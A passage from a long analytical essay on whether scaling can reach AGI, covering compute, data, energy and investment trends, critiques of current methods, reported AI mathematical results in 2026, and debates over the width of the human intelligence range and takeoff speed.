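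The size of the final training run is a poor measure of how much a company depends on scale. Suppose a company keeps its final runs the same size for three years while using ten times as many chips for experiments. Its final runs would show algorithmic progress and no scaling, even though it might not have found the better methods without the extra chips.

### What happens if investment stops growing?

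Much of the growth in effective compute depends on money. Genewein and colleagues at Google DeepMind estimate that effective compute grows about tenfold a year, which they calculate by multiplying 1.5 for hardware, 2.5 for investment and 3 for methods.

If investment stays at today's level, its yearly growth factor falls from 2.5 to 1. The same budget still buys better chips each year, and methods keep improving, so effective compute grows by a factor of $1.5 \times 3 = 4.5$ a year. The table compares this with other assumptions.

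| Assumption | Hardware × investment × methods | Growth per year | Years to grow 1,000-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trends continue | 1.5 × 2.5 × 3 | 11.25× | 2.9 |
| Methods improve sixfold a year | 1.5 × 2.5 × 6 | 22.5× | 2.2 |
| Investment frozen | 1.5 × 1 × 3 | 4.5× | 4.6 |
| Methods frozen | 1.5 × 2.5 × 1 | 3.75× | 5.2 |
| Investment frozen, methods improve more slowly | 1.5 × 1 × 2 | 3× | 6.3 |

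Freezing investment would delay a thousandfold increase by less than two years if methods kept improving at the same rate. But it would probably slow algorithmic progress too, because research uses compute and some methods become more valuable only as training runs grow. Gundlach and colleagues warn that limits on compute could slow algorithmic progress substantially. The twofold rate in the last row only illustrates such a slowdown, since nobody has measured how large it would be.

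### Will developers run out of data?

At Hoffmann's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, the text a training run needs grows with the square root of its compute. A run of $10^{26}$ operations would use about 18 trillion tokens, and if compute grows fourfold a year, the need for text doubles every year. Patel and Han say frontier models, which developers keep small to make them cheaper to run, can use up to 100 times as many tokens per parameter. At that extreme, a run with the same compute would use about 180 trillion tokens.

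The supply of human writing does not double every year. As Patel and Han put it, "we're not generating more internet". Better filtering can help, but strict filtering leaves so little text that a model has to be trained on it dozens of times. That works worse than training on a larger dataset of lower average quality.

AI may be able to produce the missing data. Developers already widely use synthetic data, training material that models generate. Genewein and colleagues think a shortage of good text may be fairly easy to overcome if models learn from their own interactions with simulations and the real world, as they do in reinforcement learning. Patel and Han see no particular reason to think synthetic data will fail, but they did not test whether it can expand a dataset without making models worse.

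The case for synthetic data is strongest in mathematics and programming, where a program can discard wrong solutions before a model trains on them. A shortage of human text might therefore slow progress on work that no program can check, while models keep improving at mathematics and programming. The shortage had not stopped progress in pretraining by November 2026, when loss was still falling at both OpenAI and Anthropic. Generating and checking synthetic data also takes compute, so using it to avoid a shortage of text increases the demand for chips.

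### Power and chips

Lu writes the energy a training run uses as

$$\text{energy} = \frac{\text{compute}}{\text{operations per joule}}$$

If compute multiplies by 3.75 each year and the number of operations per joule doubles every two years, energy use multiplies by about 2.7 each year. After five years it would be about 130 times as high. Keeping energy use constant would require efficiency to double almost twice a year. Lu counts improvements in chips, number formats, network design and software as gains in efficiency.

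A single training run can still grow a lot before power limits it. Nesov guesses that Anthropic trained its Opus 4 models with compute equal to about 25,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. That many chips would draw about 35 megawatts, at roughly 1.4 kilowatts each, including cooling and other equipment. Companies are now investing in gigawatt sites, each of which could power nearly 30 times as many chips.

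Total demand for chips is a more immediate problem. Companies use the same chips to train models, run experiments and serve paying customers, so using more for training leaves fewer for everything else. In Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, a collection of short analyses, Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla estimated in May 2026 that demand for tokens was growing much faster than the capacity to produce them.

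Supply is growing quickly too. Ben Cottier, also of Epoch AI, found that the record for compute in a single data centre had doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown about 3.3 times a year. The largest AI companies can also take a bigger share of the total. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20–30% of the world's AI compute in 2025. But even if they took all of it, their compute would grow only 3.3 to 5 times, about one year of growth at the recent rate.

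### Money

Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that AI developers had announced hundreds of billions of dollars of investment in data centres. If the industry started at $300 billion a year and increased its spending 2.5-fold each year, it would be spending $3 trillion a year after two and a half years and $29 trillion after five. The last figure is about a quarter of what the world economy now produces in a year, so spending can't grow at this rate for much longer unless AI itself makes the economy far larger.

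Believers in continued scaling can reply that compute can keep growing even if spending grows more slowly. Even with investment frozen, cheaper hardware and better methods would multiply effective compute by 4.5 each year, on DeepMind's figures. AI that does more valuable work would also earn more, and companies could reinvest that revenue. But spending could fall if investors lose confidence before the revenue arrives. Cheaper hardware would make up for a one-third cut in a single year, because the remaining two-thirds would buy as much compute as the full budget did the year before.

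Bengio and colleagues consider three paths plausible between now and 2030. Shortages of data or energy could slow or stall progress, progress could continue at its recent rate, or it could speed up dramatically if AI begins to accelerate AI research.

### How each reading of "scaling alone" fares

Scaling alone, in the strictest sense of adding compute without changing methods, looks like a slow and very expensive way to reach AGI, though more compute would still help. On the average figures from Ho and colleagues, fourfold yearly growth in compute would raise a model's score by 0.23 a year, compared with the 0.55 that frontier models actually gain. A developer that stopped improving its methods would therefore need about 2.4 years to make one year's recent progress. Its progress would also depend entirely on hardware and investment, and investment is the factor least able to keep growing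 at its present rate.

The evidence better supports the view that scaling the present paradigm is enough, because language models have kept the Transformer since about 2018 while the methods around it improved. How long this can continue depends on where the gains come from. Genewein and colleagues attribute most efficiency gains to many small changes. If they are right, ordinary engineering can probably keep producing them. Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the gains to the Transformer itself, which became more valuable as compute grew, and suggest that future progress may depend on finding a new architecture. Their evidence stops in 2023, before reasoning models, so it can't show whether large-scale reinforcement learning has already provided a similar gain.

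The broadest reading, which counts any progress that mostly follows compute, fits Kaplan's account best. Most of the recent gains came from better methods, but finding those methods took a great deal of compute. This reading could still be wrong. If it is right, new methods should arrive more slowly when companies can't get more chips for research. Limiting the size of individual training runs would not test this, because a company could still keep increasing the compute it uses for experiments.

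## What might scaling leave out?

Some critics of the scaling claim accept that more compute makes models better at what they already do, but argue that today's methods lack an ability AGI needs. Genewein and colleagues report a "relatively broad consensus" that the current recipe, which freezes a model's weights after training, is not enough for human-level AGI.

Many researchers are already working on additions to current AI, such as near-unlimited memory and learning that continues after training. Genewein and colleagues call these "evolutions" of the current paradigm, and they don't conclude that AI needs a fresh start. They reserve "paradigm shift" for something like a completely new architecture or training procedure. But an evolution can also involve a new idea about how systems learn, in which case it would go beyond scaling the current paradigm.

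In a survey published by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025), 76% of respondents also thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" to yield AGI was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to succeed. Of the 475 participants, 67% came from academia and 53% from North America, according to The Decoder. Only 19% came from companies, according to the AI safety researcher Teun van der Weij, so the result is weak evidence of what people who train frontier models believe.

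The survey also groups together people who disagree. Someone who thinks AGI is one new idea and a few years away would give the same answer as someone who thinks neural networks are a dead end. AAAI published the survey in March 2025, six months after OpenAI announced o1, so some respondents may not have counted large-scale reinforcement learning as a current approach, and no respondent had seen the results of 2026.

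### Learning from few examples

François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI tests, argues that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence because a developer can produce that skill with enough training data. He would judge intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills. His organisation, ARC Prize, accordingly defines AGI in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* as the ability to "acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can".

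Each puzzle in ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The test-taker has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Scaling up pretraining barely helped with these puzzles. By ARC Prize's own count, GPT-3 scored 0% on ARC-AGI-1 in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024. An early version of the reasoning model o3 scored 76% in December 2024. ARC Prize announced the harder ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025, and the blogger ddxgz writes in *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap* that it was "almost saturated" a year later.

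The third version replaces the grids with games. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains that the player gets no instructions and has to explore, infer the goal, work out how the game behaves and plan a series of moves. Human testers could solve every game. In May 2026 the best models scored below 1%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. A common failure was to see correctly what a move did but misunderstand the game as a whole.

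Later that year GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9%. It also learned from less experience than people needed. ARC Prize had tested about 500 members of the public and calculated the median number of actions used by those who finished each level. At its highest reasoning setting, Astra used fewer actions than the median on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI even after AI could solve the games. It doesn't consider Astra AGI, because the games are predictable and have fixed goals, unlike most of the real world.

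This is strong evidence against the claim that language models can't learn an unfamiliar task from little experience. It doesn't address a different objection from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that models generalise far worse than people do. He compared them to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours. A second student practises for 100 hours and also does well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career, but developers train models like the first. Astra may have learned each new game quickly because its training had already included a lot of practice at similar problems.

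Models train on far more text than people read. A training run of $10^{26}$ operations would use about 18 trillion tokens at Hoffmann's ratio. At 250 words a minute, eight hours a day, a person would need nearly 4,000 lifetimes of 80 years to read that much.

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt compares compute instead, in a comment on a post by Patel for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025). Greenblatt estimates that a human brain does perhaps $3 \times 10^{23}$ operations in a lifetime, about as many as OpenAI used to train GPT-3. A training run of $10^{27}$ operations would be more than 3,000 times as large. Developers could therefore build vastly superhuman AI almost immediately if they had a method that learned as efficiently as the best humans and used as little compute as a brain.

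But Greenblatt doubts that AGI requires such a method. Developers can make up for inefficient learning by building many practice environments and using far more data than a person gets. They also need to train a model only once before running any number of copies, so they can spend much more on training it than anyone could spend on training one employee. Greenblatt expects AI to automate AI research before it matches the best humans at learning on the job.

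The gains on ARC-AGI count as scaling the present paradigm because they came with reasoning models and reinforcement learning. A method that learned as much as a child from equally little data would be a new idea about how systems learn.

### Learning after training

Many advocates of scaling cite Sutton's essay *The Bitter Lesson*, but he thinks large language models are a dead end. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Richard Sutton* summarises his argument that these models can't learn on the job, so developers will need a new architecture however much they scale. An agent with that architecture would learn as it went and need no special training phase.

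In a later Sequoia Capital interview, *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton and his former student base this on the "big world hypothesis". They argue that the world is so much more complex than any agent or simulator that an agent's knowledge is always approximate, and the agent has to keep updating it. For the same reason, they consider synthetic data "a big mistake". Sutton does credit language models with roughly a quarter of intelligence.

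Patel makes a more practical case in his Dwarkesh Podcast post, based on more than 100 hours of trying to get models to help produce the show. The models did a mediocre job of tasks such as tidying transcripts and choosing clips, but the larger problem was that they didn't get better with practice. Human editors improve because they notice their mistakes and learn what the audience likes. Patel compares instructing a model to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and giving the next one written notes. No student would learn to play that way, however good the notes became. In June 2025 Patel gave even odds that AI would learn on the job as well as a person by 2032.

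One reply is that the gap is a matter of degree. Greenblatt suspects that people learn on the job mostly by noticing what went well or badly and adjusting, which is close to reinforcement learning. Models are worse at judging their own work and learn less from each attempt, but both abilities are improving. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, sees Patel's examples as a problem of systems, not learning. If a model could find the right information about a person's past work and preferences, it could adapt within its context without changing its weights.

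Patel had anticipated that reply. Coding tools already compress long sessions into summaries, and Patel found that Claude Code would then undo an improvement because the summary had left out the reason for it.

ARC-AGI-3 offers evidence on this because ARC Prize ran Astra with two kinds of memory. In the standard set-up, the model carried forward only the notes it wrote. In the other, the software preserved the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compacted long conversations.

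| Reasoning effort | Score with notes only | Score with reasoning preserved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The first column supports Patel, because written notes lost much of what the model needed. The second supports Lambert, because better memory fixed the problem without changing the model's weights. But human testers spent about ten minutes on each game, while Patel wants a video editor that understands the show after six months.

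Changing the weights after training would be a more direct fix, but networks trained on new material tend to lose what they learned before, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Sutton calls this "totally curable" with continual backpropagation, a method that keeps resetting a few little-used units so that the network can go on learning. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Downes, 2026) describes a recent experiment by Jiajun Fan and colleagues in which a language model adjusted its own weights. The researchers gave the model a broken version of itself to repair, and larger models did this better. Repairing known damage is much easier to check than learning a new job, so the experiment is only an early sign.

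AI companies have been more optimistic than Patel about continual learning. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said there was some evidence that it is "not as difficult as it seems". Anthropic's Sholto Douglas predicted that it would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026. Patel argues in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that the companies' own spending suggests otherwise, because they wouldn't pay to train models in web browsing and Excel, skill by skill, if they were close to a system that could pick up such skills on its own. The spending is good evidence that they lacked such a system then, but weak evidence about how soon they would have one. Training a skill into a model once can also be cheaper than having each copy learn it.

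By November 2026, Patel had changed his mind about timing. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he expects superintelligence by 2030, largely because AI that automates AI research would compress so much progress into a year. But in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he still maintains that missing learning abilities make models less productive. A writer of *AI 2027* had told him in 2025 that automated researchers would solve continual learning sooner than he expected.

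Better memory has narrowed the gap within a task, but nobody has shown a model that improves over months in an ordinary job as a good employee does, so the argument still stands. If longer context and better retrieval turn out to be enough, the fix will count as scaling the present paradigm. In a reply to Sutton on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel expects language models to reach AGI first and then build successors based on Sutton's vision. Those successors would need a new idea about learning, even if scaling had produced the systems that found it.

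### Models of the physical world

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for work on neural networks, argues that text records too little about the world to teach a machine how the world works. He estimates that a four-year-old has taken in at least as much data through the eyes as a large language model gets from text. He wants systems with a *world model*, which predicts the results of a system's possible actions so that it can compare plans before acting. The predictions should leave out irrelevant detail. A robot planning a route across a room needs to predict where the chairs will be, but not how every leaf outside the window will move.

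LeCun and colleagues at New York University are also working on world models that adapt. *The CDS Monthly Research Feature* (NYU CDS, 2026) describes one that adjusts while it plans, for cases where the lighting has changed or an object weighs less than expected.

The usual reply is that a network trained on enough data will form a world model by itself because it needs one to predict well. Astra's behaviour on ARC-AGI-3 supports this to some extent. It used a compact notation of its own to record where objects were and how they interacted. In another test, where it could write and run code, it wrote programs for a maze game with guards. These programs covered navigation, combat and moving patrols, and another checked its predictions against what it saw. By any practical standard, these were models of an unfamiliar world that it could use for planning.

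But they were models of simple worlds, where the same action always has the same effect. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that leading systems still struggled to reason about physical space. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), the economist Ege Erdil predicts that by the end of 2027 AI will be able to control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. His median date for full automation is 2040.

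The evidence has weakened the claim that language models can't form world models, but it doesn't yet show whether they can learn enough about the physical world. The answer matters less for AGI defined as the ability to do "most cognitive tasks" than for robots, since a system can write contracts without being able to fold laundry. Training the same kind of network on video and robot data would count as scaling. LeCun's proposal goes further because it changes what the network learns to predict. Genewein and colleagues list explicit world models among the possible paradigm shifts.

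### Reliability

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022) that neural networks work best when rough answers are good enough and mistakes do little harm. He doesn't expect scale to remove the mistakes, and wants to combine neural networks with symbolic systems, which follow explicit rules.

Developers have since built something close to that. Models now run code and use proof checkers, both of which follow explicit rules. A model's mistakes on the way to a proof don't affect the result as long as the checker rejects them all. Supporters of scaling can argue that neural networks learned to use these tools, while Marcus can argue that the networks needed symbolic tools to become reliable.

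No such checker exists for most questions of fact. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures how often they guess when they don't know. It takes the questions a model didn't answer correctly and calculates the share that the model answered wrongly instead of admitting that it didn't know. The figures come from *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) and *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026).

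| Model | Guessed when it didn't know |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% |

Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 questions out of 100. If the first answered 59% of the other 40 incorrectly, it would get about 24 wrong. If the second answered only 4% of them incorrectly, it would get about two wrong and admit ignorance on 38. Both would be 60% accurate, but only the second would be much use to someone who couldn't check the answers.

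How developers score answers can help to explain guessing. Suppose a right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses $k$ points. If the model has a probability $p$ of being right, a guess is worth

$$p - k(1-p),$$

which is positive only when $p > k/(1+k)$. With no penalty for wrong answers, any guess is worth making. With a penalty of one point, the model should answer only if it is more than 50% sure, and with three points, 75%. Developers can therefore discourage guessing without inventing a new kind of system, provided that the model can estimate its own chance of being right.

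The wide spread between models suggests that guessing is not a fixed property of neural networks. Genewein and colleagues are less sure, and list false statements among the problems that might require major changes, because training data doesn't come labelled with how uncertain each statement is. But they say newer models have improved on every problem they list.

Long, messy tasks are a harder test. Bengio and colleagues reported that systems often failed to recover from basic errors in longer workflows. The podcaster Rob Wiblin describes tests using simulated vending machines, an "AI Village" that organises live events, and a real café and shop where AI managers deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork. He finds that models still struggle with complex real-world tasks, and considers the gap between models' performance on clean and messy tasks one of the four biggest unresolved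 questions in forecasting AGI.

Marcus's argument is therefore much weaker for tasks where a program can check the work, but it still stands for other tasks. Better scoring, more practice and more checking would all count as scaling the present paradigm.

### Forming new concepts

Genewein and colleagues discuss a possible limit they call the "abstraction barrier", an idea they credit to their co-author Alexander Lerchner. Today's models learn mainly from human writing, in which people have already turned the world into concepts, so models may be able to recombine those concepts but not form fundamentally new ones. On this view, models are improving quickly because they are mastering what humans already know how to describe and check, and their progress could slow once they have mastered it.

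Genewein and colleagues imagine training a modern model on as much text as today, but limited to the science known before Newton. They think it highly improbable that the model could reason its way to general relativity, let alone quantum mechanics, without calculus, universal gravitation or electromagnetism to build on. It might have to form such concepts from raw observations and test its ideas by experiment. Progress would then depend partly on how fast chemicals react and objects move.

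Mathematical results from 2026 are the best available test of how far AI can go beyond what people know. In May, an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs among a set of points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (The Decoder, May 2026).

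In October 2026, AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a foundation of theoretical computer science. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values for $n$ variables can satisfy a list of conditions, each involving at most three of the variables. It holds that, for some constant $c > 0$, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least about $2^{cn}$ steps in the worst case. The new algorithms need only $2^{o(n)}$, where the exponent grows more slowly than $n$. *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, October 2026) reports that an internal Claude model found the core of Anthropic's algorithm with no human input.

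Then, on 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician who works at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how much the number of primes can differ from a simple estimate. By his own account, Alpöge steered the search, starting in an easier setting and then moving to one where he hoped to combine two ideas. Claude supplied a key idea near the end of the proof. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports that two organisations behind the proof-checking language Lean and its mathematical library endorsed the result the next day.

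These successes are part of a broader pattern. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), the LessWrong writer djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved in the previous six months, more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025. Counterexamples, which can require more searching than understanding, made up only a fifth of AI results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

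These results rule out the loose version of the abstraction barrier, in which AI can only repeat or lightly rearrange what people have already worked out. It is harder to tell whether they contain new concepts. The Riemann proof arrived as about 17 million lines of code. Alpöge's attempt at a readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop" (Romero, 2026, *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*). Within a week Anthropic had used Claude to shorten the code to 76,000 lines (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI #196*). That makes any new idea in the proof easier to find, but people may still not be able to understand it.

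Other results have been easier to follow. Researchers posted simpler refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis within days, according to Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026). Experts have also worked through an earlier AI proof of a weaker relative of the Riemann hypothesis. One mathematician called its implications "staggering" in Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). If mathematicians start building new theories on ideas from such proofs, that would be good evidence that AI can form useful concepts.

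Even that wouldn't settle the strict version of the argument, which is about forming concepts from raw observations. Mathematicians had already defined the primes and the zeta function, and a proof needs no experiment. Nobody can run the thought experiment as stated, because far too little text survives from before Newton. It also sets a very high bar, since getting from pre-Newtonian science to general relativity took many people more than two centuries, with experiments along the way.

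The strict version therefore remains undecided, but it is a weak objection to the claim that scaling can reach AGI. Most people never invent a fundamental scientific concept, so a system could match a typical human without inventing one. Genewein and colleagues present the barrier as a possible obstacle to getting from AGI to superintelligence. They suggest that large groups of AGIs might surpass human level even if no single system could form new concepts. Removing the barrier might take a paradigm shift towards systems that learn by interacting with the world.

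## How wide is the range of human intelligence, and is it a useful benchmark?

The human range on a given task is the span between a weak or novice human and the best human. AGI matches a typical human, so getting from there to superintelligence means crossing the upper part of this range. AI could do that almost at once if the range is narrow, but that step alone could take years if the range is wide.

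### Yudkowsky's argument for a narrow range

In a 2008 essay, *My Childhood Role Model*, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that the range is narrow. He drew intelligence as a long line, with a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein all near the left-hand end and a lot of empty space to the right. People usually picture only the stretch from the village idiot to Einstein. Yudkowsky reasoned that these two have the same brain parts and differ by a few minor genetic tweaks at most, so the distance between them is "tiny, in the space of brain designs", and far smaller than the distance from the idiot to a chimpanzee. Nick Bostrom makes the same point in *Superintelligence* (2014), writing that a dumb and a clever person have "nearly indistinguishable minds" from a less human-centred point of view.

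Yudkowsky also sees no reason for progress to stop at Einstein. Human brains evolved for hunting and for arguing over who gets the meat, and they struggle to multiply two three-digit numbers without paper, so he finds it amazing that Einstein could do physics with one. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter disagreed with the picture when he saw it at a conference in 2006, saying that Einstein should be far off to the right.

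In Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017), the blogger Scott Alexander applied the argument to forecasts. If AI reached the level of a mouse in 2020 and a chimpanzee in 2030, it might reach the level of an average person on 1 January 2040 and Einstein on 2 January. This assumes that engineers need little time to close a small gap in brain design, and we can check that assumption.

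### How long did AI take to cross the range?

The research group AI Impacts checked how long machines have taken to get from weak human play to the best. Katja Grace, its lead researcher on the question, argues in *The range of human intelligence* that the range is wide, because this has typically taken decades. The table adds times for Go and for ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition (AI Impacts, 2020), and for the video game StarCraft (AI Impacts).

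| Task | From | To | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner (1957) | Above the highest human rating (2006) | 49 years |
| Draughts | Respectable amateur (1952) | Beat the second-highest-rated player ever (1994) | 42 years |
| Go | Beginner | Superhuman | Over 30 years |
| StarCraft | Beginner | High professional | About 20 years |
| ImageNet | Untrained human | Trained human | 3 years |

Computers' progress through the human range in Go can look slow or sudden, depending on the starting point. In 1997 the best program won a prize for beating an 11-year-old who had given it an 11-stone head start. In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, by four games to one. According to Slate Star Codex, the last step, from never having beaten a professional in a fair game to beating a champion, took six months. Before that, Go programs had improved fairly gradually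 for decades.

Chess is the best-documented case because its ratings put people and machines on one scale. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) uses about 800 points as a beginner's rating. Magnus Carlsen reached the highest human rating, 2882, in 2014. The 1984 figure below comes from *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*.

| Year | Program | Rating | Points gained per year since the previous row |
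|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | Bernstein's program | about 800 | |
| 1984 | Novag Super Constellation | 1631 | 31 |
| 2006 | Rybka 1.2 | 2902 | 58 |
| 2020 | Top program on the Swedish rating list | 3558 | 47 |

Machines therefore gained 2,102 points in 49 years, or about 43 a year. If we draw straight lines between the rows, they passed the average player (1500) in about 1980 and took roughly 26 years to go from average to the best. The early part of this record is less certain than the later part because AI Impacts could not find the source of the 1957 rating. The rate of progress did not change much when machines overtook people. Machines gained another 656 points in the next 14 years, enough to make the 2020 program about a 44-to-1 favourite against Rybka.

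Even overtaking the best human chess players took machines years. Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in a match in 1997, but no machine's rating exceeded the human record until nine years later.

These cases don't directly refute Yudkowsky's picture, because his line measures something else. Most of its length lies below the village idiot, whereas chess has almost nothing below the human range, since the first complete chess program already played like a beginner and mice don't play at all. Most of the examples are also games, which people choose partly because the contest is close. A commenter on Alexander's post observed that nobody stages contests between humans and computers at compiling spreadsheets. AI Impacts had not investigated arithmetic, where machines overtook people very quickly, so its sample probably makes crossings of the human range look slower than they typically are.

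There is also a difference between a wide range and a slow crossing:

$$\text{crossing time} = \frac{\text{width of the range}}{\text{speed of progress}}$$

The chess record shows that the human range was wide relative to the pace of progress in the twentieth century, but progress is faster now. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the compute a dollar buys has grown about 1.5-fold a year for six decades, or more than 400-million-fold over 49 years. With effective compute growing tenfold a year, a field starting today would get the same increase in about nine years. Chess programmers also improved their methods, so matching their total progress would take longer, about 17 years if better methods contributed as much as better chips. At today's pace, AI might therefore take one or two decades to cross a range as wide as the one in chess, instead of five.

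### Are crossings getting faster?

On some tasks, AI has recently crossed the human range in much less than a decade. On ARC-AGI-3's games, AI went from below the human range to above the median person within months in 2026. ARC Prize's comparison is with the median person, so it doesn't show whether GPT-6 Astra beat the best testers.

Mathematics took a little longer, with about two years between o1, for which a high-school competition was still a useful test, and the systems that solved famous open problems in 2026. Genewein and colleagues also list a proof about the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow.

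However, we should expect any list of recently completed crossings to look fast, because it leaves out the slow ones that are still unfinished. A crossing that began in 2023 and finished by 2026 cannot have taken more than three years. Such a list would omit self-driving cars, which seemed to Alexander in 2017 to have been stuck for a while between the worst human drivers and the best. It would also omit robots' handling of objects, which AI Impacts put somewhere in the "fumbling and slow" part of the human range for some tasks, with nobody expecting normal human ability soon.

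The crossing time also depends on the chosen starting date. Programs were proving simple theorems in the 1950s, so someone who counted mathematics the way AI Impacts counts chess might give it a crossing time of 70 years. *How Broad is the Human Cognitive Spectrum?*, a forum discussion, raises the same problem with AlphaZero, which learned superhuman chess within hours by playing against itself. The discussion doesn't count those hours as the crossing time, because other programs had reached a weak human level decades earlier, but it suggests that AlphaZero's speed may be more relevant to forecasting how fast transformative AI would cross the human range.

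The speed of takeoff depends on what the first AGI lacks. If more training with the same method can take it from typical human ability to the best, that step would take about as long as a training run, which is weeks or months. If it needs new methods, the step would take as long as researchers need to find them, as it did for most of the history of chess. The results from 2026 suggest that existing methods can now take a system far up the human range on work where a program can check the answers, but they are much weaker evidence about other work.

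### Why similar brains can perform so differently

AI Impacts uses mutation to explain how human brains could be nearly identical even though chess programs took half a century to get from the level of the worst players to that of the best. Each generation acquires new harmful mutations, and natural selection removes them only gradually, so people vary in how many small faults their brains carry. Breaking a random part of a machine often makes it work worse, but this doesn't mean the machine was easy to design or that adding a random part would improve it. In the extreme case, a brain-dead person's brain has much the same structure as a working one, but nobody would infer that engineers who could build the first could easily build the second.

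People with similar bodies often perform very differently in both physical and mental work. The fastest runners are about twice as fast as mediocre ones over 100 metres and four times as fast over a mile. AI Impacts cites a 1957 finding by William Shockley that the most productive researchers in a laboratory often produced at least ten times as much as the least productive. In one year of the Putnam, a university mathematics competition, a third of the entrants scored zero and someone scored 100. Some of these gaps come from training and motivation rather than ability, so they are only rough evidence about intelligence.

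Alexander considered a more radical possibility, that Yudkowsky's line is wrong. If a mouse scored 10 on some scale of animal intelligence, a chimpanzee 20, an average person 100 and Einstein 200, most of AI's progress would take place inside the human range. He used brain volume as a crude check. In a sample of 46 men, it ranged from 1,050 to 1,500 cubic centimetres, a spread of 450, while the smallest of those brains was between 550 and 775 cubic centimetres larger than a chimpanzee's. But volume is a poor guide to intelligence. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) puts its correlation with IQ at about 0.3 and notes that the mathematician John von Neumann was far more productive than the average person without having a brain twice the size.

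Alexander saw that if the range of human intelligence is wide, AI would take longer to cross it, which is good news, but there would also be reason to worry. Evolution would have produced that range, and the even larger gap between chimpanzees and Einstein, in very little time, so intelligence might be easy to increase once a system has the right basic design.

### From chimpanzees to humans

The human and chimpanzee lines separated only a few million years ago, and humans have since been to the Moon. People who expect a fast takeoff often cite this as a precedent for a small change in design causing a huge change in power.

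Human brains are about four times the size of chimpanzee brains, but Yudkowsky attributes most of the difference in ability to better algorithms. He concludes only that large gains in intelligence don't always need exponentially more computation, since human intelligence did not require a hundredfold increase in brain size. He also argues that if better algorithms had only let our ancestors do the same thinking with fewer resources, their brains should have shrunk. They grew instead, until the brain was using about a fifth of the body's energy, which suggests that better algorithms made extra brain tissue more valuable.

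In a 2021 exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky argued that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the "brain tech" of humans but less than 10% of the impact on the world. Likewise, an AI nearly as good as the first powerful one may achieve very little.

AI safety researcher Paul Christiano had already answered the argument in his essay "Takeoff speeds", which Richard Ngo quotes at length in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*. He argued that evolution selected individual chimpanzees for their own reproduction, not for science, technology or the ability to build up a culture, and an individual gains little from passing knowledge to the next generation. Simple changes that would have made chimpanzees much better at technology could therefore go unused for a long time. But AI developers select for usefulness all along, so they should find such changes early, and usefulness should rise more smoothly.

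In the comments on Ngo's post *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah compares this to a physicist who picks up abstract algebra late but quickly, having already learned a lot of mathematics for physics. The physicist's ability at algebra jumps only because algebra was never the aim before. Shah's point is that evolution "wasn't trying, not that it was dumb".

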